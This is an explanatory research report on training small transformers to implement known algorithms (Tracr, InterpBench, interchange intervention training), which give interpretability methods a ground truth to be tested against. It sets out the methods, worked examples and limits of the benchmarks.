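# Training models to implement known algorithms with natural-looking weights

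## What it means to train a known algorithm into a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its methods produce claims about which steps a network follows and which of its parts carry them out. To test such a method, researchers need a network whose steps they already know. They can get one by choosing an algorithm first and training a network to follow it. The training uses gradient descent, the standard procedure that gradually changes a network's weights to reduce its error, but it also requires the network to reach the right answers by the chosen algorithm, in parts that the researchers picked beforehand. The result is a planted-circuit model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) call these models "semi-synthetic transformers" in *INTERPBENCH*, the main collection of them.

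### Transformers, circuits and interventions

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to this running vector, which is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the stream as a shared communication channel from which every component takes its input and to which it adds its output. If h is the stream at the start of a layer, then, ignoring normalisation, it becomes h′ = h + Attn(h) after the attention part and h″ = h′ + MLP(h′) at the end of the layer.

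The attention part consists of several attention heads in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the positions in the sequence, takes the weighted average of what it extracts from them, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which is a plain feed-forward network, computes new quantities at each position using only the vector at that position. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

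Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can isolate one head's contribution to it and swap that contribution for another. They can also treat the network as a graph. The nodes are usually heads and MLP layers, and an arrow runs from each node to every later node that its output can reach. A circuit is the set of nodes and arrows that carries out a given task.

Researchers find out what a node does by changing its value and observing the effect on the network's output. The most informative change is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the node's value, then runs the network on the base but replaces the node's value with the recorded one. Everything downstream computes as usual. If the final output changes, the node carried information that the output depends on.

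The same operation works on an algorithm written as a graph of variables, which is called the high-level model, while the network is called the low-level model. If a node is supposed to hold a certain variable, swapping the node's value in the network should give the same output as swapping the variable's value in the algorithm, given the same base and source.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The task is to answer "true" only if two inputs are both true. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each input, and joins them with "and". The network has two hidden units. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the first unit computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second input, and the second unit computes 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second input.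 The network answers "true" when the units sum to more than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right because only true–true, which sums to 1.05, exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the base is false–true, the source is true–false, and the first unit is swapped. In the algorithm, the first variable becomes true and the second stays true, so the answer is "true". In the network, the units add up to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the answer is "false". The network and the algorithm agree on 26 of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs, two variables), or 81.25%. The network answers all four ordinary inputs correctly, but its internal computation does not follow the algorithm. Training an algorithm into a network means repairing such mismatches on a larger scale. Here, one training update on a mismatched swap raised the agreement to 32 out of 32 and left the four ordinary answers unchanged.

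An interchange intervention is also called resample ablation, because it replaces a node's value with the value the node takes on another, sampled input. Mean ablation instead uses the node's average over a dataset, and zero ablation uses zeros. These two are cruder because they may give the node a value it never takes on any input.

The choice between resampling and zero ablation can change which circuit scores better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of candidate circuits of equal size and measured how often a standard score ranked the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well above the other. For a language-model task about completing year ranges, this happened in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. They also used resampling to judge which circuit did less well, which favours resampling, though hardly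 enough to explain so large a gap. Their explanation is that every ablation gives the remaining nodes inputs they would not receive in the intact network, and that this affects some circuits more than others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a more extreme case in pretrained language models, where zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely about the same neurons".

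### Why circuits found by hand make a poor answer key

We can't score a new circuit-finding method by comparing its output with a language model's true circuit, because nobody knows the true circuit. Researchers have instead mostly compared the output with circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand.

The most popular of these comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task is indirect object identification: after "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the attention heads responsible in a manual study, and later work used their circuit as ground truth. Gupta and colleagues checked it on 10,000 samples by measuring the node effect, the share of cases in which an interchange intervention on a node changes the output. The mean effect was 0.028 for nodes inside the circuit and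 0.009 for nodes outside it, and some outside nodes had larger effects than some inside ones. The comparison excludes the first MLP layer, which has an effect of 0.999 but no clear label because the manual study never examined it. These results don't prove the circuit wrong. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the effects may be low because the network has backup components that take over when a node fails. But a method that returned one of the stronger outside nodes would score lower for it, and we couldn't tell whether that node belonged in the circuit.

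More careful manual work would not remove the difficulty if a network has no single correct circuit to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) exhaustively searches small networks trained on exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The search found many sub-networks that each computed the function perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a related theorem for language models. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that quite different sets of connections must produce almost the same output. The theorem proves that such alternatives exist, but not how common they are in practice.

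Knowing the task is also not enough to identify the circuit a network learns. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. They were trained to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of units that carried the odd-or-even variable, using a threshold of 90% success in interchange interventions, had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

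So the ground truth has to come from something other than inspection. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) describes the lack of a reliable ground truth as a persistent bottleneck for the field.

### Compiled, natural and planted-circuit models

If nobody can determine with certainty which algorithm a trained network uses, one can instead start with a known algorithm and build a network that implements it. There are two ways to do this, and ordinary training is the standard of comparison for both.

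| Kind of model | Where the weights come from | Weights learned? | Algorithm known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | A compiler writes them from a program | No | Yes, by construction |
| Natural | Gradient descent on inputs and correct outputs | Yes | No |
| Planted-circuit | Gradient descent on correct outputs and on the chosen circuit | Yes | Yes, as far as the training succeeded |

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built the compiler, Tracr, at Google DeepMind. It takes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes each entry of a sequence separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation chooses a set of positions for each position and averages their values, as an attention head does. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It marks every "x" with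 1 and every other token with 0, then, for each position, selects all positions up to and including it and averages their marks. For the input "x a c x", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr turns such a program into weights in six steps. It traces the program into a graph of operations, works out which values each variable can take, and translates each operation into a ready-made MLP or attention block. It then assigns the blocks to layers, stacks them into one model in which every variable has its own dimensions of the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices. Most of the weights are zero because the variables have separate dimensions. The "x"-counting model's stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. The MLP layer that computes the marks writes only to their dimension, so its output weights to the other 13 are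 zero. The same is true of the attention head and the answer. Tracr also fills the first and last places in the model with components that do nothing, because its layout starts with attention and ends with an MLP layer, while this program needs the MLP layer first.

Unlike compiled models, trained networks spread information over many dimensions and often store more features than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition. Tests on compiled models can therefore be misleading. For example, a method that only listed the components with non-zero weights would do well on many compiled models but would be useless on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

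They also tried to make their models more realistic. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x"-counting model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without loss. A compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original, where 1 would mean the same direction. The compiled model had used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a token, and the compressed one seems to have switched to a single number. The network therefore departed from its program even though only one matrix was trained, with a penalty for departing from the original layer outputs. The gain in realism was also limited because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, components that were entirely zero remain in the compressed model.

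A planted-circuit model goes further in both respects. Gradient descent sets all its weights from the start, and the training signal includes swaps like those above, so drift from the algorithm counts as an error.

### A short history

Geiger and colleagues first described interchange intervention training (IIT) in December 2021, before it was used to build test objects. Their aim was to bring prior knowledge about a task's causal structure into models that still learn from data. They tried this on a puzzle with handwritten digits, commands in a grid world and inference between sentences, and measured whether the models generalised better and followed the intended structure more closely. Tracr came out in January 2023, and one of its stated purposes was to test interpretability methods.

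InterpBench combined Tracr with IIT. A Tracr model serves as the high-level model, and a second transformer, with more attention heads than the task needs, learns to follow it. IIT does not constrain nodes outside the circuit, which here include the extra heads, so Strict IIT (SIIT) adds a penalty whenever such a node changes the output. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) released the first version of the benchmark, with 17 models, in July 2024. Sixteen followed RASP programs written by GPT-4, and one followed a simplified form of the indirect-object circuit. The later version has 86 models, of which 59 follow programs from TracrBench, a separate collection of RASP code. The models are small, and most took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics card. Geng and colleagues used ten of them as their cases with known mechanisms in October 2026.

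### Two questions to keep apart

A network trained to implement a known algorithm should contain the intended circuit and look like a network that ordinary training would have produced. Evidence of one property is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. A compiled model certainly contains its intended circuit, but it doesn't look like a trained network. We don't know what circuit a natural model contains, even though it looks natural by definition. The models that Gupta and colleagues trained with plain IIT had weights that closely resembled those of natural models, yet nodes that were supposed to be idle changed the output.

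The two aims may also conflict, because the more strongly training enforces the circuit, the more it may change the network in ways that ordinary training would not. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that their SIIT models had very small gradients. They suspect this happened because they trained the models until every swap in the validation data gave the correct result. A method that relies on gradients could then fail on these models for reasons unrelated to how well it finds circuits in natural models.

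## Choosing the algorithm, and what the choice leaves out

To train a planted-circuit model, someone must first write out its full algorithm as a graph of variables, each simple enough for an attention head or an MLP layer to compute. Nobody knows how to write such algorithms for much of what language models do, so the existing collections consist of tasks that people could write programs for. This limits what a good score on them can mean.

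Of InterpBench's 86 models, 26 follow RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote after Gupta and colleagues showed it some examples. Another 59 follow the TracrBench programs, and the last follows the simplified indirect-object circuit, which Gupta and colleagues coded by hand.

### frac_prevs, line by line

The "x"-counting program described earlier is called frac_prevs, and it is Case 3 in InterpBench. Lindner and colleagues wrote it as their main example for Tracr, and later papers use it to illustrate trained models too. It has three lines:

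```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", the first line gives the marks 1, 0, 0, 1.

The second line ignores the tokens and compares only their positions. With four tokens, the result is a table with one row per position, where a 1 marks a selected position:

```
1 0 0 0
1 1 0 0
1 1 1 0
1 1 1 1
```

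The third line averages the selected marks row by row, which gives 1, (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 and (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

The first line becomes an MLP layer, and the other two become one attention head, with the table as its attention pattern. The circuit therefore has two nodes and one intermediate variable, is_x, that passes between them.

Suppose we swap that variable, using "x a c x" as the base and "a x x a" as the source. The marks become 0, 1, 1, 0, and the output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. A network that implements the program must show the same change in output when we swap the output of its MLP layer. The second and fourth positions stay at 1/2, so anyone who checked only the last position would miss the effect of the swap.

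### How people and GPT-4 wrote the programs

Writing RASP takes practice because a program handles all positions at once. A sorting program, for example, counts how many other numbers are smaller than each number and uses that count as the number's new position, because it can't step through the list swapping neighbours. For the list 3, 1, 2 the counts are 2, 0, 1, which puts the 1 first, the 2 next and the 3 last. Two equal numbers would get the same count and so the same position, so the full version first adds to each number a small fraction of its original position.

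TracrBench was an attempt to hand this work to language models. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, started from 121 simple tasks. Language models had suggested many of them, the two authors picked out the suitable ones, and a few came from earlier work. They then gave GPT-4 a description of each task and asked for a RASP program. Each program had to pass five checks:

1. It compiles and runs without errors.
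2. Its outputs match those of a handwritten Python function on 1,000 random inputs of up to ten elements.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which rejects some programs that would not turn into equivalent weights.
4. Tracr can compile it into a transformer without a runtime error, such as a division by zero.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs.

Thurnherr and Scheurer also read the programs themselves, found only 49 of the 121 correct, and wrote the other 72 by hand. In a later test on 101 of the tasks, the best setup solved 57, with 20 example programs in the prompt and up to five attempts per task. The same model solved 96% when it could write ordinary Python, so the tasks were easy and RASP was the obstacle. These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence of what current models could do.

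People filled the gaps, so TracrBench isn't limited to programs that GPT-4 could write. Most of its programs are short, with around six RASP operations, though the longest has 43. The prompt also steered their style by telling the model to use the aggregate operation to move elements and to avoid using it to average several elements, which is how frac_prevs uses it.

Combining RASP operations at random could produce far more programs, and other researchers have done this to train networks that translate weights back into code. Thurnherr and Scheurer object that such programs are often hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms. Even with the source code, it would be hard to judge a method's explanation of such a program.

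### The simplified indirect-object circuit

The hand-coded circuit has three components that work in sequence. In the earlier example, "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", the duplicate token head finds the repeated token, "John", and outputs the position where it first occurred. If no token repeats, it outputs −1. The S-inhibition head (S stands for the subject, John) copies the token at that position and passes it to the name mover head, which raises the score of every name except that one. This leaves "Mary" as the answer.

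The published circuit contains 26 attention heads, and groups of them do jobs that single components do in the simplified version. The simplified version also lacks the backup components that GPT-2 small may have. The simplified circuit is best read as a textbook version of the mechanism, and recovering it doesn't show that a method could recover the original from GPT-2.

The trained network is small too, with six layers, four heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Gupta and colleagues assigned each component of the algorithm to an entire layer. The answer key therefore doesn't distinguish between the heads within a layer, whereas the original study was largely about what individual heads do.

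This model is closer to a language model than the others are in one respect. The training enforces the circuit only at the last token of each sentence, where the name has to appear. At all other tokens, the network learns only to predict the next token.

The circuit also shows that the algorithm doesn't have to be a RASP program. Any graph of variables works if a computer can run it and swap its variables. Two researchers who extended the benchmark in 2024 wrote several more such graphs by hand. One checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. It keeps a running total, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one, then tests whether the total ever falls below zero and whether it ends at zero.

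### Most of the tasks don't need attention

A task that treats each token separately, such as doubling every number in a list, doesn't need attention heads, because no information has to move between positions.

This report uses InterpBench's own task descriptions to count the tasks that treat tokens separately, meaning that the output at each position depends only on the token at that position. Squaring each number qualifies, but dividing each number by the length of the list doesn't, because the length depends on the other positions. The tables list 84 distinct tasks in 85 rows, because Case 19 (removing consecutive duplicates) appears twice.

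| What the output at a position depends on | GPT-4's programs | TracrBench programs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the token there | 10 | 41 | 51 |
| The token and its position number | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Other tokens, or the length of the input | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| Total | 25 | 59 | 84 |

Of the 84 tasks, 51 (61%) apply one function to each token. Another five also use the token's position, for example to set every third element to zero. Only the remaining third need information from elsewhere in the input. Three of the 51 (spam detection, adding up digits, and divisibility by 3) are judgement calls because their descriptions are ambiguous, but reclassifying them would barely change these proportions.

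The component counts agree with this. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) labels the role of every component in 84 InterpBench circuits. The resulting collection, AgenticInterpBench, leaves out the indirect-object task. It has 163 components, of which 120 are MLP layers and 43 are attention heads. Circuits have between one and ten components, with an average of 1.94. Since there are only 43 heads, at least 41 of the 84 circuits have none.

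Khan and colleagues gave each component one of five role labels. In frac_prevs, the MLP layer that marks each "x" is an "indicator", and the head that averages the marks is an "aggregator".

| Role | Components |
|---|---|
| Mapper | 72 |
| Combiner | 33 |
| Aggregator | 32 |
| Indicator | 15 |
| Router | 11 |

Mappers, which turn one value into another, make up 44% of the components. An agent that always answered "mapper" would therefore label 44% of them correctly, which matters for anyone who uses the labels to score explanations. The best AI agent tested labelled 79% correctly.

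The imbalance grew as the benchmark did. Of GPT-4's programs, 40% treat each token separately, compared with 69% of those from TracrBench. The TracrBench programs that became trained models were disproportionately the simple ones, since by the same rule only 42 of the 101 tasks in TracrBench's published list treat tokens separately. That list also includes sorting, ranking, finding the median, checking for palindromes and shifting a list by one place, but InterpBench has no model for any of these.

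This is probably because programs with several steps are harder to train into a model. Every model in the later batch agrees with its algorithm on at least 99.9% of swaps, which looks like a threshold for inclusion. If so, the benchmark contains only algorithms that the training method handles well, and we can't use its near-perfect scores to estimate how often the method fails.

The 16 RASP-based models that Gupta and colleagues used in their main experiments are somewhat more varied, although eight of them treat each token separately. Eight of the 16 also seem to have a single-node circuit, since Gupta and colleagues report the same value for the smallest and largest node effects in each circuit. A method only has to pick out one MLP layer to find such a circuit.

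The two researchers who wrote the bracket algorithm also reviewed the tasks that were public in mid-2024. They concluded that some didn't work as intended and that some were pure memorisation. They considered five the most robust:

- Case 3, frac_prevs
- Case 4, the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones
- Case 18, labelling each token as rare, common or frequent
- Case 19, removing consecutive duplicates
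- Case 21, extracting the unique tokens

All five need information from other positions. The complaint about memorisation is easy to understand for the rest. If the vocabulary is fixed and each output depends on one token, the network can store one answer per token, with no intermediate steps for an interpretability method to find. Case 8 may be an example of a task that doesn't work as intended. It returns its input unchanged, and at least one node officially in its circuit has a measured effect of 0.00.

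Frac_prevs is thus a better test than most of the benchmark's 84 tasks, but it is unusual. Only three of the tasks output a continuous number, and one of those is frac_prevs again with longer inputs. The other 81 output one of a fixed set of answers. Results may not carry over between frac_prevs, the field's favourite example, and the rest of the benchmark.

### What RASP can and cannot express

RASP is a fairly expressive language. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the paper that introduced it, and their own examples go as far as checking whether several kinds of brackets are balanced. RASP's limits come mostly from its resemblance to a transformer.

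A RASP program unfolds into a fixed graph of operations. It may contain a loop, but neither the number of repetitions nor the choice between two branches can depend on the input. Each step that moves information between positions takes up an attention layer, so the number of such steps is also fixed. If each clue in a puzzle points to the next, a RASP program can be written to follow three clues, or ten, but no single program can follow chains of every length. Language models can partly overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, which a program that runs once from input to output can't do.

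The output must also be exactly as long as the input, which makes some TracrBench tasks look odd. Inserting a zero after each element loses the second half of the list, and removing duplicates can only mean overwriting them with zeros. Replying to a question doesn't fit the format, because the length of the reply is part of the answer.

Attention in RASP is also cruder than in a trained network. A position is either selected or not, and all selected positions count equally, while a trained head can give every position a different weight. Tracr adds more restrictions. For instance, a program can't combine two selections with "and" or "or", which is why the sorting program needs its trick with small fractions. These restrictions mostly make programs less convenient to write, since Lindner and colleagues explain how to rewrite any RASP program to satisfy them.

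In another respect, RASP is too permissive, because an elementwise operation can be any function. TracrBench's program for recognising prime numbers wraps an ordinary Python loop that tries out divisors in a single RASP operation. When a variable has a fixed set of possible values, Tracr turns the operation into a lookup table, so the compiled transformer just stores the answer for each number in its vocabulary. The programs for square roots, Fibonacci numbers and spelling words backwards also become lookup tables, so a researcher who looked for the original algorithms inside these models would not find them.

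Lookup tables also limit the size of the problems. Tracr works out in advance every value that each variable could take, which is practical with a dozen tokens. A table over all pairs from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly that of GPT-2, would have 2.5 billion entries.

Many things that language models do can't be written as a short program, in RASP or any other language. We can describe how a network might look up a country's capital, but the program would still need an entry for every country, and a model stores many other kinds of facts. Continuing a paragraph in a suitable style is even harder to program, because it depends on many weak cues that nobody can list. A new programming language wouldn't help, because we don't know the algorithm. Even for indirect-object identification, which researchers had studied closely, the planted algorithm is a simplification.

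Each model in the benchmark also has only one algorithmic circuit, while predicting text involves many subtasks at once. Gupta and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations. Later work has trained several circuits into one model, but for the same kind of small task.

### Why researchers use small tasks anyway

The main advantage of using a known algorithm is that the labels are exact. A program gives the correct output for any input and the correct value of every intermediate variable, which no dataset of natural text provides. Descriptions of components can be just as well grounded. Khan and colleagues traced each component to the variable it was trained to carry and wrote its description from the source code. A description of a circuit found by hand in a language model would be a hypothesis.

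Training data is also easy to generate. For their main models, Gupta and colleagues sampled between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs per task and ran the compiled model to get the answers. Random inputs don't suit every algorithm, though. Almost every random string of brackets is unbalanced, so a network that always answered "unbalanced" would be right about 99% of the time. The researchers who planted the bracket algorithm had to build a dataset with set proportions of balanced strings and of strings that fail only one of the two tests. They needed the second group for the swaps, because if most strings fail both tests, changing the result of one test rarely changes the answer, and the training signal is weak.

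A newer argument against using famous circuits is that an AI agent doing interpretability research may simply repeat what it has read about them. Khan and colleagues therefore left the indirect-object task, whose circuit in GPT-2 small is famous, out of their collection. An agent is much less likely to have read about the components of a small network that labels tokens as rare or frequent.

This protection is incomplete. InterpBench's code and circuit labels are public, so future models may train on them. Simple tasks are also easy to guess from a few examples. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, it inferred the answer in four cases from the example inputs and outputs, without loading the network. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 turn into 4, 8, 12 can guess that the task is doubling without looking at the weights. If the circuit is a single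 MLP layer, a correct guess also describes that component almost completely.

Gupta and colleagues defend the small models as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that can't find the right circuit here won't give faithful results on a large language model. This is a reasonable argument for rejecting methods, unless the failure comes from a peculiarity of the training, such as the very small gradients mentioned earlier. It gives much less support to a method that succeeds, especially if the method's average score comes mainly from tasks in which one layer does the whole computation. Reporting results separately for the 28 tasks that depend on other tokens or on the input's length would make such scores more informative without requiring new models.

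## Assigning the algorithm to parts of the network: interchange intervention training

After choosing an algorithm, researchers decide which part of the network should carry each of the algorithm's variables. This assignment is called the alignment map, Π, where Π(V) is the set of nodes that should carry the variable V. Researchers fix the map before training, and interchange intervention training (IIT) then adjusts the weights until the map is correct.

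In InterpBench, the map for frac_prevs has two entries:

| Variable | Node in the compiled model | Node in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| is_x | MLP layer, first layer | MLP layer, first layer |
| frac_prevs | Attention head, second layer | One attention head, second layer |

### The loss and the accuracy

Let H be the high-level model, L the low-level model, b a base input and s a source input. Swap(M, b, s, V) stands for the output of model M on b when V takes the value it has on s. Geiger and colleagues define the IIT loss for a variable V as follows:

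```
sum over pairs (b, s) of  Loss( Swap(H, b, s, V), Swap(L, b, s, Π(V)) )
```

In words, we make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, measure the difference between their outputs, and add up the differences over all pairs. Loss can be any ordinary measure of error. Gupta and colleagues use cross-entropy for tasks with a fixed set of answers and mean squared error for tasks where the answer is a number.

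Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts agreements instead of measuring distances:

```
IIA = share of pairs (b, s) with  Swap(H, b, s, V) = κ( Swap(L, b, s, Π(V)) )
```

κ turns the network's raw output into an answer, usually by picking the option with the highest score. The loss omits κ because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, unlike the number of correct answers.

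One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a base, a source and one variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the algorithm with the swap and keep its output as the label.
3. Make the same swap in the network, which takes one run on the source and one on the base.
4. Compare the output with the label and adjust the network's weights.

Gupta and colleagues also update the network on the base without any swap, so that it keeps giving the right answers when nobody intervenes.

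Only the network receives gradients. The last step treats the label as a constant, because if training could also change the algorithm, both might change until they matched, and we would no longer know which algorithm the network follows.

The label has to come from the algorithm because a swap often puts the network into a state that no input produces, so no dataset contains the right answer for it. In the two-input "and" network described earlier, the mismatched swap left the hidden units at 0.45 and 0.5. No input gives this combination, since even true–true gives 0.5 and 0.55, but the algorithm still gives the answer "true".

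In Geiger and colleagues' version, the correction flows back through both runs. It passes through the swapped node into the source run, which supplied that node's value, and through the other nodes into the base run. A weight that both runs use before the swap therefore receives a correction from each run.

The "and" network is too small for any weight to be updated through both routes, but it shows each route separately. The source input was true–false, and the update raised the first unit's weight on the first input from 0.45 to 0.5012. The base input was false–true, and the update raised the second unit's weight on the second input from 0.5 to 0.5512. The two weights of 0.05 stayed the same because their inputs were 0 in the relevant runs.

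### An example with two branches

InterpBench's Case 4 computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones. It has two branches, each of which works like frac_prevs, and a subtraction that joins them. At the last position of a three-character string, swapping only the open fraction works out like this:

| | Open fraction | Closed fraction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
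| Base "(" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Source ")" | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Base with the source's open fraction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The label is 0, which neither input gives on its own. The network can only produce it by combining the open fraction from one input with the closed fraction from the other.

IIT rules out a shortcut that ordinary training would never penalise. In a string that contains only brackets, the closed fraction is always 1 minus the open fraction, so the output equals twice the open fraction minus 1. A network trained on such strings could answer every one correctly without counting closing brackets. After the swap, however, it would output 2 × 1/3 − 1 = −1/3 instead of 0, a squared error of 1/9, so IIT penalises it on the first pair of this kind.

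### When everything passes through one node

The swap is less informative for frac_prevs. Its output depends on the tokens only through is_x, so swapping is_x replaces everything that distinguishes one input from another:

```
Swap(H, b, s, is_x) = H(s)
```

In the earlier example, the swap gave 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, which is also what the program outputs for the source, "a x x a", without a swap. The network can therefore match the label without combining parts of two inputs.

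Such a swap still tests where the computation happens. The residual stream also carries the original tokens, so the attention head could read them directly without using the MLP layer's output. Swapping that output would then leave the answer for the base input unchanged, and the loss would be large.

Swapping the MLP layer or the head doesn't test composition, meaning how the steps fit together. Suppose the MLP layer writes a different code for each token, the head averages these codes to get each token's share of the sequence so far, and the output step keeps only the share of "x". This network averages before it picks out "x", while the program picks out "x" before it averages. The network would still pass every swap of the MLP layer or the head.

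The same limit applies to circuits with a single node, where a perfect IIA shows that the answer passes through the right node but shows almost nothing about how the network computes it.

### InterpBench's mapping and architecture

InterpBench's high-level models are mostly compiled transformers, so their variables are already the outputs of heads and MLP layers. Gupta and colleagues map each MLP layer of the compiled model to the MLP in the same layer of the trained network, and each head to a randomly selected head in that layer. The random choice shouldn't affect training, since the heads in a layer are interchangeable beforehand. It also prevents a circuit discovery method from scoring well by always naming the first head.

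Matching the layers one to one guarantees that each variable comes after the variables it depends on. But it also forces the trained network to do each step in the layer the compiler assigned it to. A natural model could spread one step over two layers, or do two steps in one layer.

Compiled models usually have one or two heads per layer. Gupta and colleagues used up to four so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. If a network had only the nodes it needed, a circuit discovery method could get a perfect score by returning every node. The frac_prevs network, with four heads in each of its two layers, has ten nodes: eight heads and two MLP layers. Only two of them belong to the circuit, so a method has to reject the other eight.

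They also halved the dimension of each head. The residual stream is as wide as all the heads in a layer combined, and the MLP layer is four times as wide as the stream. For example, if the compiled model's heads had 12 dimensions, a trained network with four heads would have 6 dimensions per head, 24 in the stream and 96 in each MLP layer. Although each head is smaller than in the compiled model, the stream doesn't have to be narrower.

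The indirect-object model's map is coarser and assigns a whole layer to each component of the algorithm, so gradient descent can divide the component's work among that layer's heads. Gupta and colleagues weight the swap losses at the last token ten times as heavily as the ordinary next-token loss at the other positions.

### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues aimed to improve generalisation and interpretability, not to build test models. They compared IIT with three alternatives. Standard training uses only inputs and correct outputs. Multi-task training also requires that a small classifier can read each variable from its assigned nodes. Data augmentation makes new inputs by swapping parts of existing ones and uses the algorithm to label them.

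The first task shows a network four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, with 0 to 3 pointing to the top-right digit, 4 to 6 to the bottom-left one, and 7 to 9 to the bottom-right one. Some digits never appear in certain positions in the training pictures, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, and the test measures whether the network can handle them there. The algorithm has one variable per digit, and the alignment map assigns each variable to the matching quarter of an early layer in ResNet18, a standard image network.

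Geiger and colleagues also allowed swaps between different quarters, which they call typed interventions. For example, they could copy the network's internal value for a 2 at the bottom left to the top right, where no training picture has a 2.

| Training | Correct answers, test | IIA, training | IIA, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
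| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT without typed swaps | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| IIT | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

IIT did better than the alternatives, but without the typed swaps the network failed the test almost completely. Data augmentation, which moves pieces of the pictures, came within about three percentage points of IIT. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from training on familiar digits in unfamiliar places, with only a slight advantage to moving them inside the network rather than in the picture.

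An IIA near 90% can be unimpressive, so we need the score of an ordinarily trained network for comparison. The standard network reached 88.80% on the training data without being trained on swaps. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to the design of image networks, which keep information from one area of a picture together.

The second task gives the network a command, such as walking to a small red circle, and a grid world, and asks for a sequence of actions. The algorithm's variables include the target's size, colour and shape and its distance from the agent. Geiger and colleagues assigned each of these to a slice of a hidden vector. They tested four kinds of novelty and report the share of action sequences that were entirely correct:

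| Training | New colour–shape pair | New size–shape pair | New direction | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98% | 41.67% | 0.00% | 5.72% |
| Multi-task | 76.91% | 39.46% | 0.00% | 9.05% |
| IIT | 74.12% | 65.65% | 0.26% | 10.20% |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.37% | 74.84% | 14.72% | 25.82% |

IIT helped most with new combinations of size and shape. Multi-task training did slightly better on colour, and IIT alone barely helped with new directions.

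For the third task, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The algorithm had a single intermediate variable, the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases. IIT brought accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the variable was assigned to the sixth layer or later. Data augmentation also gave almost perfect accuracy, but very low IIA. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a model can behave well without having the intended structure.

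The choice of map also mattered in all three tasks. In the digit task, training worked only when each quarter of the layer lay directly above its own digit, and it was ineffective in layers close to the output. In the grid world, the choice of hidden states substantially affected the results, and in BERT, the earliest layers gave lower accuracy. Training can therefore fail even with a suitable algorithm if its variables are assigned to the wrong parts of the network.

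Most later uses have kept to the original aim. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to T5-small, a language model whose tokens are usually longer than one letter. It gives each character in a token its own 16 dimensions of a 512-dimensional hidden state and uses typed swaps so that a letter has the same code wherever it occurs. Accuracy on spelling errors that only the context can resolve rose from 36.59% to 46.55%. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe *pyvene*, a software library that supports this kind of training directly.

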